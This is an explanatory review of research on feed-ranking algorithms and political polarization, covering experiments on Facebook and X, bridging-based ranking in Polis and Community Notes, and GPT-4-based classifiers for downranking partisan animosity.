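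The original team replied that their results compared time order with Facebook's algorithm at the time, and that readers should not extend them to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and noted that their article had already warned a different algorithm might have given different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers had not discussed them widely.

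Most of this dispute concerns misinformation. It bears on polarization less directly, since an unusually calm algorithmic feed would have differed less from the chronological feed. A newer result from the same project makes it less likely that this smaller difference hid a large effect. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms and found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from those sources. But their experiment also took place during the 2020 election, so the emergency measures may have affected it too.

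### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of turning it on as well as off. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could pay people to use either without the company's cooperation. They recruited active users through the polling firm YouGov, and 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for seven weeks that summer, so some switched and others kept the feed they had. About 85% said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed.

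The table shows the effect of switching compared with staying, in SDs. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative views or more polarization.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
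| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarization. For example, among people who had started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

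A shift of 0.124 SD is modest. If views follow a bell curve, the average person who switched was more conservative than about 55% of those who stayed. But the shift took only seven weeks, and the treatment was a setting X already offered to everyone.

A small sample does not explain why switching off had no effect, because this half of the experiment was about three times as large as the other. A rough 95% interval for its effect on the combined attitudes, calculated from the published p-value, runs from −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been near −0.12.

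X's algorithm changed users' policy opinions but not their feelings about the parties, so a study that measured only affective polarization would have found no political effect. Supporters of the two parties may also have moved further apart on policy, because the shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views were largely unchanged. The researchers warn that their sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

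### Why switching off can show nothing

The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. News organizations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while the liberal share barely changed, from 32.0% to 33.0%.

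People then followed some of the accounts that the algorithm showed them. Gauthier and colleagues obtained lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Those who had switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely than those who had stayed with the chronological one to follow conservative activists (0.18 SD), but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. This also changed what they would see in a chronological feed, which is made up of posts from followed accounts. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from the minority who ran a browser extension at the end.

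Switching the algorithm off does not reverse this process, because people don't unfollow the accounts it led them to. Imagine a user who chose 50 accounts herself and later followed 30 activists the algorithm showed her. If she changes to a chronological feed, she still gets posts from all 80. An experiment that compares her with a similar user who keeps the algorithm measures only what the ranking adds from that day on. It misses the effect of the previous years of ranking, because that affected both users equally.

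The 2020 chronological-feed experiment was of this kind, since it took people off Facebook's and Instagram's default algorithms. Its null result is good evidence that a company can't depolarize its existing users within three months by giving them a chronological feed, but weak evidence about whether the algorithm had influenced them earlier. Nyhan and colleagues similarly caution that cutting like-minded content, as their own experiment did, might reduce polarization less than adding it would increase polarization. They also found that the effect was no different for people who had joined Facebook more recently, which is slight evidence against a large buildup over time.

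Studies that had people leave Facebook fit Gauthier and colleagues' explanation. In a 2018 experiment they cite, leaving reduced political polarization. This evidence is only suggestive, because leaving removes much else besides the followed accounts and the ranking.

The asymmetry might also have arisen because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had kept the default. They were somewhat older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. Randomly assigning feeds to brand-new users would settle whether these differences explain the asymmetry, but nobody has yet done so on a large platform.

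The conservative direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative in that setting, and that the same objective could favor other views elsewhere. X has since changed its prediction model and its weights. The lesson about followed accounts is more likely to last, because it depends only on people following accounts that a feed suggests. A platform that adds a chronological option therefore gives its existing users a feed that the old objective has already influenced.

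### Ranking by what users say they want

Ranking by stated preferences seems like a natural fix for an algorithm that picks political posts people don't especially want. Milli and colleagues tested this on the posts they had already collected. For each participant, they took the roughly 20 posts from both feeds, sorted them by the participant's answers (yes, indifferent or no) and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random.

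The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the feed from Twitter's algorithm, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

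Suppose a Democrat sees a post mocking Republicans, a post mocking Democrats and a polite Republican argument for lower taxes. She says she wants more posts like the first and none like the other two. A system that follows her answers will show her half as many insults, but all of them will be about Republicans, and she will no longer see the polite Republican argument. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between a feed ranked by stated preferences and Twitter's feed in how posts made participants feel about either side.

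In-group bias can therefore persist even when people stop to think. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, which defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preferences reduced the in-group content people saw. When asked for their preferences, people may be willing to correct a habit of favoring their own race but see nothing wrong with favoring their own party.

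The exercise was small, and the researchers did not plan it in advance. Each person had only 20 posts, about half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose from. A platform could search thousands. Unlike the researchers, though, it would have to predict most of the answers, because users rarely answer questions about posts. Facebook does this with its surveys on whether a post was worth the user's time. Nobody has shown that a feed ranked by predicted answers would look like one ranked by real ones.

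A small change to the sorting rule removed much of the bias. With only three possible answers, many posts tie, so the tie-breaking rule strongly affects the result. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of posts without hostility toward political opponents, instead of at random, the feed contained far fewer hostile posts and did not show participants more posts from their own side. The judgment about hostility affected only the order of posts that users had rated equally.

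## Ranking by approval across opposing groups

A feed ranked by one user's answers can drop the other side's politest arguments, because only that user's opinion counts. Bridging-based ranking counts the opinions of both sides. Most working versions use diverse approval, which scores an item by whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The best-known example is Community Notes, which attaches readers' corrections to posts on X.

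### The argument for bridging

*Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) introduced the term, and its argument is mainly about incentives. Attention brings money, votes and status, so a ranking system that gives attention to people who provoke conflict will lead politicians and journalists to provoke more of it. Ovadya proposes giving the attention to content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. For example, a feed would favor an immigration article that helps each side understand the other over an angrier one, even if the angrier one would keep people scrolling longer.

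A bridging feed could show a Democrat a post by another Democrat, as long as Republicans liked it too. This is different from showing people more posts by their opponents, which Ovadya notes can increase polarization. He also points out that the system can work from patterns of reactions without analyzing the text, which helps with video and with languages that software handles badly.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, say the goal of bridging is mutual understanding and trust, not getting everyone to believe the same things. A person might learn that her opponents' values are closer to hers than she thought and still keep all her positions. Their goal therefore has more to do with reducing affective polarization and misperception than with reducing issue polarization.

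The argument that ranking by approval across opposing groups benefits society is openly speculative. It holds only if approval from both sides is a good sign that a post improves understanding, and if creators make more such posts once a platform rewards them. A trial that alters only its participants' feeds cannot test whether creators would respond this way.

### Scoring a post by two groups' approval

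Suppose 100 people are split into opposing groups of 70 and 30. Post A delights the larger group and annoys the smaller one, while about half of each group approves of post B.

| | Approval in the group of 70 | Approval in the group of 30 | Total approval | Lower of the two rates | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Post B | 55% | 50% | 53.5% | 0.50 | 0.275 |

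Total approval puts A first, while the other two scores, both of which are in use, put B first. *The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, reports that Remesh, a consultation platform the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, takes the lower approval rate. Polis, a similar platform that informed Taiwan's policy on ridesharing, multiplies the rates.

The two scores can produce different rankings. Blair and colleagues give an example with the same group sizes, in which 60 of the 100 people approve of a statement. If 42 of them come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, both groups approve at a rate of 60%. If 30 come from each group, the rates are 43% in the larger group and 100% in the smaller. The first case scores higher by the lower rate (0.60 against 0.43), and the second scores higher by the product (0.43 against 0.36).

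The disagreement comes from two different ideas of what a bridge is. Remesh's score is highest when a statement does equally well in every group. Polis's score, for a fixed number of approvers, is highest when the statement links as many pairs of people from different groups as possible. With two groups, 30 approvers in each make 900 such pairs, while 42 in one and 18 in the other make 756. A designer who wants to protect minorities from being outvoted may prefer Polis's score, but it can rank a statement that most of the majority rejects above one that 60% of everybody accepts.

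A definition must also settle how much broad appeal should count against sheer popularity. Blair and colleagues propose a family of scores that makes this choice explicit. With $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two approval rates and $w$ for the first group's share of the population, the score is

$$M_p = \left(w\,a_1^{\,p} + (1-w)\,a_2^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The designer picks $p$. At $p = 1$ the score is total approval, and as $p$ falls toward minus infinity it approaches the lower of the two rates. The formula cannot be used directly at $p = 0$, so the score there is $a_1^{\,w} a_2^{\,1-w}$. The scores for posts A and B are as follows.

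| $p$ | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.535 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.535 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Minus infinity | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Post B overtakes post A at some value of $p$ between 0.5 and 0. As with X's weights for replies and likes, no data can show which value of $p$ is correct.

### How Polis finds the groups

Remesh usually works with groups that the organizers name in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. Polis infers them from votes. Participants submit short statements on an issue and vote on some of the statements that others have submitted. The software then takes four steps:

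1. It arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and fills each gap with that statement's average vote.
2. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, to place each participant on a flat map. People who voted alike end up close together.
3. It divides the map into clusters with an algorithm called k-means, which assigns each person to the nearest cluster center and moves the centers until they settle.
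4. It multiplies each statement's approval rates across the clusters. The result is the statement's group-informed consensus score.

With clusters $g = 1, \dots, G$ and an approval rate of $a_g$ in each, the score is

$$C = a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_G$$

A cluster of 50 people affects the score as much as a cluster of 5,000. Scores also fall as the number of clusters grows. Approval of 80% in every cluster gives a score of 0.64 with two clusters and 0.41 with four, so scores from conversations with different numbers of clusters can't be compared.

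Blair and colleagues' main criticism is that Polis and Remesh each rely on a single division of the population. Suppose a population has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, with 30 homeowners and 20 renters in each party. If every homeowner approves of a proposal to end rent subsidies and every renter rejects it, the proposal has 60% approval in both parties and appears to bridge them fairly. But when the same people are grouped by housing, approval is 100% among homeowners and 0% among renters, so the proposal would score zero on either system.

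Their solution is to let every other statement define its own division, between the people who approve of it and the people who don't. The system scores the proposal against each division and averages the results. One version is easy to describe without any groups at all. It takes every pair of people who approve of the proposal and adds up how much they disagree elsewhere:

$$B(x) \propto \sum_{i,j \,\in\, x} d_{ij}$$

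The sum covers all pairs of people who approve of statement $x$, and $d_{ij}$ is the share of statements on which persons $i$ and $j$ voted differently. In tests that included votes from two French presidential elections, the new scores were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's, which matters because most participants vote on only a few statements. But $d_{ij}$ depends on which statements people submit. If ten statements say nearly the same thing about parking, the division over parking counts ten times.

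Statements with the best scores may also make a poor summary of a discussion. A view that 30% of participants hold strongly will still score badly if the rest reject it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically compared bridging algorithms with other methods on how well the chosen statements represent the participants. An organizer who wants to record the disagreements as well as the common ground needs a second rule for choosing statements.

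### How Community Notes scores a note

On Community Notes, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. The system has no record of anyone's party. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system infers viewpoints from the ratings. The researchers worked at Twitter, where the system was originally called Birdwatch.

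The model predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The overall mean, $\mu$, reflects how often raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept, $i_u$, is higher for generous raters. The rater factor, $f_u$, and the note factor, $f_n$, place raters and notes on a single scale of viewpoints, which the model learns from who agrees with whom. The product of the two factors raises the prediction when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and the system uses it to decide whether to show the note to the public.

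An example shows why this differs from counting votes. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, left-leaning raters have a factor of −1, and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. Ten people rate each of two notes.

| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Share of all raters | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
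| Note 1 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note 2 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note 1, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the one on the right, which matches the ratings. Much of the note's popularity came from the makeup of its audience, and the viewpoint factor accounts for that part. Note 2 was equally popular on both sides, so viewpoint explains none of its popularity and its intercept is high. Birdwatch's earliest rule required at least 84% of ratings to be helpful, which would have published note 1 and held back note 2. The newer rule requires an intercept of at least 0.40 and does the reverse.

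Often only one side has rated a note at all, and then the ratings alone can't show whether it has broad appeal. The model handles this through the quantity it minimizes when it is fitted, which adds a penalty for large values to the prediction errors:

$$\sum_{u,n} \left[\, e_{un}^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2) \,\right]$$

Here $e_{un}$ is the gap between a rater's actual and predicted rating of a note. With the 2022 penalties of 0.15 and 0.03, an intercept added five times as much to the total penalty as a factor of the same size. Ratings are therefore attributed to viewpoint where possible. If only left-leaning raters had seen a note and all had found it helpful, the exact fit with the smallest penalty in the example above would have an intercept of about 0.12, and the note would remain pending until someone on the right approved of it.

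The full procedure first dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, then fitted the model and gave each note a provisional label. It then removed raters whose early ratings had matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes, and fitted the model again. These filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless and hostile raters, but they could also exclude thoughtful people whose views fit neither camp.

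X has revised the details since 2022, so the constants above are out of date. It still requires enough contributors "from different points of view" to rate a note helpful, and it publishes the code and data. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) used the data to map the viewpoints of 1.07 million raters. Among the 600,000 or so with at least 50 ratings, scores on the main scale had two distinct peaks, which suggests that the model is detecting a real division between two camps. Scores on a second scale showed no such split.

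### Evidence from Twitter, Facebook and X

Wojcik and colleagues tested Birdwatch in surveys of American Twitter users who were not contributors. Some saw a potentially misleading post alone and others saw it with a note. In December 2021, notes chosen by the model made people 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Democrats and Republicans also found the model's notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about 3 and 10 percentage points respectively.

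The December survey probably overstated the model's performance, because the researchers used it to choose among several algorithms, and the top scorer in such a comparison tends to have benefited from chance. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. That survey also included notes that scored too low to be published, which may explain part of the difference. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the model's notes helpful. When Twitter later showed notes to a random subset of users, those users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts with notes.

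These are good results for a system that corrects misleading posts, but the researchers did not measure whether diverse approval reduces hostility. Notes reduced agreement with a post's claim but had no significant effect on whether people called the post accurate. The researchers suspect that some readers accepted the correction but still felt that the post reflected a larger truth.

Facebook appears to have tried ranking comments by diverse approval. Ovadya wrote in 2022 that there was reason to believe the company had begun ranking comments higher if they drew positive reactions from a diverse audience, which might reduce the need for moderation. Stray and colleagues cite a leaked internal document that describes this work. A leaked account of a company's own experiment is weaker evidence than a published trial, and fewer comments needing moderation would not show that readers had come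 to think better of their opponents.

In July 2025, X began a pilot that applied the idea to ordinary posts. Some Community Notes contributors saw a callout on posts that were getting likes from people with different perspectives, and could say what they liked or disliked about the posts. The pilot could show whether X can find such posts, but not whether seeing more of them changes people's attitudes. None of the main weights listed for X's feed in late 2026 is for approval across perspectives.

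### A controlled comparison of five feeds

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) compared diverse approval with other objectives. About 500 Americans voted up or down on 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts with a right answer, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

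The researchers then used those votes to build feeds for about 1,000 other Americans. Each person saw three posts per topic and gave an opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. The posts came from one of five rankings:

- **Random:** any three posts.
- **Engagement:** the posts with the most votes, up or down.
- **Personalized engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
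- **Bridging:** the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- **Accuracy-based:** posts that the other side had upvoted and the reader's own side had passed over, on the theory that these contain inconvenient facts.

To measure consensus, the researchers drew simulated groups of 100 from each condition and checked how much the spread of opinions had narrowed. The table shows how often a group that saw the bridging feed gained more consensus than a group that saw another feed, averaged over the three topics. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

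| Compared with | Bridging did better |
|---|---|
| Personalized engagement | 65% |
| Engagement | 38% |
| Random | 35% |
| Accuracy-based | 33% |

Bridging beat only the feed most like those on today's platforms and did worse than three posts picked at random. The researchers call this partial support for bridging because they had preregistered that a win above 51% against any single rival would count as partial support. The final version of the paper, published in 2026 under the same title, also reports partial support.

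The result doesn't rule out a benefit from better forms of bridging, because this feed rewarded posts for similar upvote rates on both sides, not for high ones. A post that 5% of liberals and 5% of conservatives upvoted would rank above one with 60% and 50%. Ranking by the lower of the two rates would reverse that order. Ovadya and Thorburn also don't treat consensus as the goal of bridging, and the experiment did not measure feelings about the other side.

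The comparison with the random feed is also uncertain. Each condition had only about 200 people, and the thousands of simulated groups reused the same people. Results also varied considerably between topics. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports that neither bridging nor accuracy-based ranking was best in every situation.

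On the forecasts, accuracy-based ranking improved a group's average answer more than bridging did in 57% of comparisons, but more than plain engagement ranking did in only 17%. The personalized engagement feed got the most upvotes, and readers rated its posts the most insightful. But Burton and colleagues conclude that it led to less consensus and less accurate beliefs than any other feed. Their figures support the claim about consensus more clearly than the one about accuracy, since the accuracy-based feed beat the random feed more often (67%) than it beat the personalized one (60%).

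### Controversial topics can disappear

A system that ranks everything by diverse approval may push politics out of view, because opponents agree more easily about recipes than about abortion. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (2024), using data on 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging could raise the quality of the websites near the top of the ranking but also move links about controversial topics down.

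A hypothetical feed has room for two of four posts and ranks them by the lower of the two groups' approval rates. A recipe scores 0.80, a football result 0.70, a fair summary of an abortion bill 0.45 and an attack on the bill's opponents 0.10. The feed shows the recipe and the football result, which have nothing to do with politics, and leaves out the summary, which is the kind of post that bridging was meant to reward.

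Milli, Thorburn and colleagues suggest fixing this by taking topics into account. A platform could first decide how many places each topic gets and then rank posts by diverse approval within each topic. If abortion gets one of the two places, the reader sees the summary because it outranks the attack. The platform then has to label topics reliably and decide how much of each to show. It could keep the feed's previous mix of topics so that the new objective doesn't change how political the feed is. Stray and colleagues' Diverse Approval feed did something similar by replacing political and social posts only with others of that kind.

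Community Notes has a similar problem, because a misleading post stays uncorrected if raters can't agree on a note. *Two Fault Lines* shows how much the share of notes that become public varies by topic.

| Topic | Notes written | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
| Guns | 11,640 | 11.3% |
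| COVID-19 and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |

Notes about scams were three times as likely to be published as notes about COVID-19. Part of the gap could reflect weaker notes on divisive topics, since people may write them to win arguments. But the order is also what we would expect if the main obstacle to publication were getting opposing camps to agree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, regard this as a design flaw and a danger to elections.

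Jay Baxter, one of the system's creators, acknowledges in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that no note appears when raters who have disagreed in the past cannot agree on one. But he says a note that only one side finds helpful might not have changed many minds anyway. He also says many notes do appear on polarizing subjects, often to correct simple factual errors, such as a two-year-old video of a bombing being presented as new. This is a reasonable defense of a labeling system that depends on being seen as fair. It is less convincing when a false claim is spreading days before a vote, because a note that persuades only some of the people who see the claim might still be worth having.

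### Agreement is not accuracy or understanding

Opposing groups can agree on something false. Burton and colleagues give the example of a society trying to predict how far the sea will rise by 2100. The question has a right answer, so steering everyone toward a shared belief would be harmful if that belief were wrong. Disagreement can also make a group's average estimate more accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

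Baxter answers, for Community Notes, that people who usually disagree tend to find the same note helpful only when it is accurate. The Birdwatch surveys offer some support, since the notes changed beliefs in the intended direction among supporters of both parties. Ovadya also cites research in which ratings from enough Birdwatch users matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly closely. But raters on Community Notes are asked whether a note is helpful, and they often have a source to check. People who like an ordinary post aren't asked that question, so a flattering myth about the nation's founders could get likes from supporters of both parties.

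People can also approve of a post that doesn't help them understand the other side. Almost everyone likes a photo of a puppy, but seeing one doesn't improve their opinion of their opponents. Ranking only within political topics excludes such photos but leaves bland political posts, such as a senator's holiday greetings. A designer can ask raters a more demanding question than whether they like a post, such as whether it helped them understand the other side, but few users answer such questions.

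### Coordinated raters

Diverse approval makes it easier to bury a post, because losing one group's support is enough to push it far down the ranking. In the earlier example, 15 of the 30 members of one group approved of post B. If ten accounts join that group and vote against the post, the group's approval rate falls from 50% to 37.5%. A score based on the lower of the two groups' rates therefore drops by a quarter, while total approval drops by only about a tenth, from 53.5% to 48.6%.

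Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes what looks like an attempt of this kind. An account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false story that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin shots. A note refuting it was rated helpful within about three hours. The account's owner then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its helpful status. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because notes also lose that status for ordinary reasons as more ratings arrive. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other.

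Promoting a bad note is harder, because the attackers need approval from accounts that the model places on opposing sides. A patient group could prepare such accounts by having half of them rate like typical left-leaning users and half like typical right-leaning ones. Birdwatch's filter on raters' records counted only early ratings, made before a note had a public label, so the accounts could not build a good record by copying the label. That slows preparation, but accounts that rate sensibly for months and then act together would still pass the filter.

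## Ranking by the content of a post

Ranking by diverse approval requires ratings from both sides, so it can't score a post until people have seen it. Content-based ranking can score a post as soon as it appears, because a classifier bases the score on what the post says, regardless of who likes it. The designer has to define in advance what counts as good or bad content, and a flaw in that definition affects every post.

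### From a concept to a score

Designers usually start from a concept that social scientists have already defined and measured. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from the eight attitudes that Voelkel and colleagues measured in their study of 25 treatments. They turned these into a ranking objective in five steps:

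1. They wrote a codebook. Voelkel and colleagues' survey questions measure people, so Jia and colleagues wrote rules for judging how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers. For partisan animosity, a post scored 1 if it had neither name-calling nor emotion or exaggeration, 2 if it had one of these, and 3 if it had both.
2. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand. Each post's eight ratings added up to a total between 8 and 24. The two agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).
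3. They put the same rules into prompts for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and refined the wording on 205 of the posts.
4. They compared GPT-4's ratings with the human ones on the other 200 posts.
5. They used the scores to rank a feed and measured its effect on readers.

The table shows how well GPT-4 agreed with the human coders on each factor.

| Factor | Meaning | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
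| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | 0.81 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against them | 0.73 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to cooperation between parties | 0.69 |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other party's supporters | 0.69 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 0.61 |
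| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Skepticism of facts that favor the other party's worldview | 0.51 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic acts to elect one's own side | 0.32 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | −0.09 |

GPT-4's total scores put the posts in much the same order as the human totals (a rank correlation of 0.75), but the evidence is weak for two of the factors, undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates. The coders gave 99% of the test posts the lowest rating on each, which left about two posts per factor for testing whether GPT-4 could recognize undemocratic content. On undemocratic practices, GPT-4 matched the coders 72.5% of the time, while giving every post the lowest rating would have matched them 99% of the time. The prompt may be part of the reason,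 because it told GPT-4 to give a 2 for name-calling or exaggeration even when a post supported nothing undemocratic.

A designer can sort posts by the classifier's score alone, as Jia and colleagues did, or combine it with the platform's existing score:

$$S' = S - \lambda h$$

Here $S$ is the engagement score, $h$ is the classifier's score from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is a weight the designer chooses. Under X's 2023 weights, the attack on a politician in the earlier example scored 0.85 and the housing explainer 0.675. If the classifier gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the attack falls to 0.40 and the explainer only to 0.625.

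### The rubric in a test feed

Jia and colleagues first ranked feeds with the human ratings to test whether the idea worked, then asked whether a model could apply it. In March 2023, they randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to read one of six feeds of 60 political posts or no feed. Participants then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer. The table compares each group's hostility with that of people who read a feed ranked by engagement.

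| Condition | Difference in hostility (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| Antidemocratic posts ranked lower | −5.0 |
| Chronological | −4.8 |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Antidemocratic posts hidden behind warnings | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Equal balance of left and right | −1.0 (not significant) |

In one experiment, ranking antidemocratic posts lower reduced hostility by 0.25 standard deviations relative to engagement-based ranking, but a chronological feed reduced it just as much. This is evidence against ranking political posts by engagement, and it gives no reason to prefer downranking antidemocratic posts to chronological order. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices.

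The content warnings used the same ratings as the other two rubric-based feeds but were far less effective for Republicans. People who saw the warnings were much more likely to feel that the platform threatened free expression (0.57 to 0.77 SD more than with other feeds). Readers didn't react this way when the system quietly moved or replaced the same posts, but that may only be because they didn't notice.

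In June 2023, the researchers repeated the test with 558 new participants and added a feed ranked by GPT-4's scores. The GPT-4 feed reduced hostility by 5.5 points, compared with 5.9 for the feed ranked by human scores. GPT-4's mistakes on the two rare factors evidently made little difference to the result.

These effects look large compared with the null result of Facebook's 2020 chronological-feed experiment. Jia and colleagues suggest this is because their feed contained only political content and they measured feelings immediately after people read it.

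### The field experiment on X

A test on people's own feeds followed in the summer of 2024. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank X's For You feed as it loaded, without X's cooperation, and reported the results in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

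A small classifier first picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5, a faster and weaker model than GPT-4, then answered a yes-or-no question about each of the eight factors. The system flagged any post with at least four yeses. At the start, it flagged about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds, or roughly a tenth of all the posts they saw.

The 1,256 people who completed the study were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with a control group whose feeds kept X's ranking. Both lasted ten days, with three days of normal feeds and seven of altered ones.

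In the reduced-exposure experiment, the system moved each flagged post down by

$$\text{places} = \text{position} \times \text{number of factors} \times 10$$

A third-ranked post with five factors dropped 150 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so most participants would never have reached it. In the increased-exposure experiment, the system inserted flagged posts that X had recently recommended to other participants of the same political leaning. It drew them from the 100 with the highest scores.

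The table shows effects relative to the control groups, with 95% intervals in brackets. All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Flagged posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
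| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both intervals for the final survey come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the two experiments used different participants and moved feelings in opposite directions. The outcome measures only warmth toward opponents, so cooler feelings toward one's own party can't explain the shift. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

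The two shifts were similar in size, although the reduced-exposure feed moved an average of 85 posts a day and the increased-exposure feed added about 11. The added posts were unusually extreme and came from feeds on the participant's own side, so the experiment can't show whether adding and removing posts are equally powerful, or whether the number, intensity or direction of the posts mattered most.

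The effects on anger and sadness didn't appear in the post-experiment survey, which asked how often people had felt these emotions on social media in the past week. Calm and excitement didn't change at all. The seven other attitudes in the rubric didn't change either, once the researchers had corrected for testing several outcomes.

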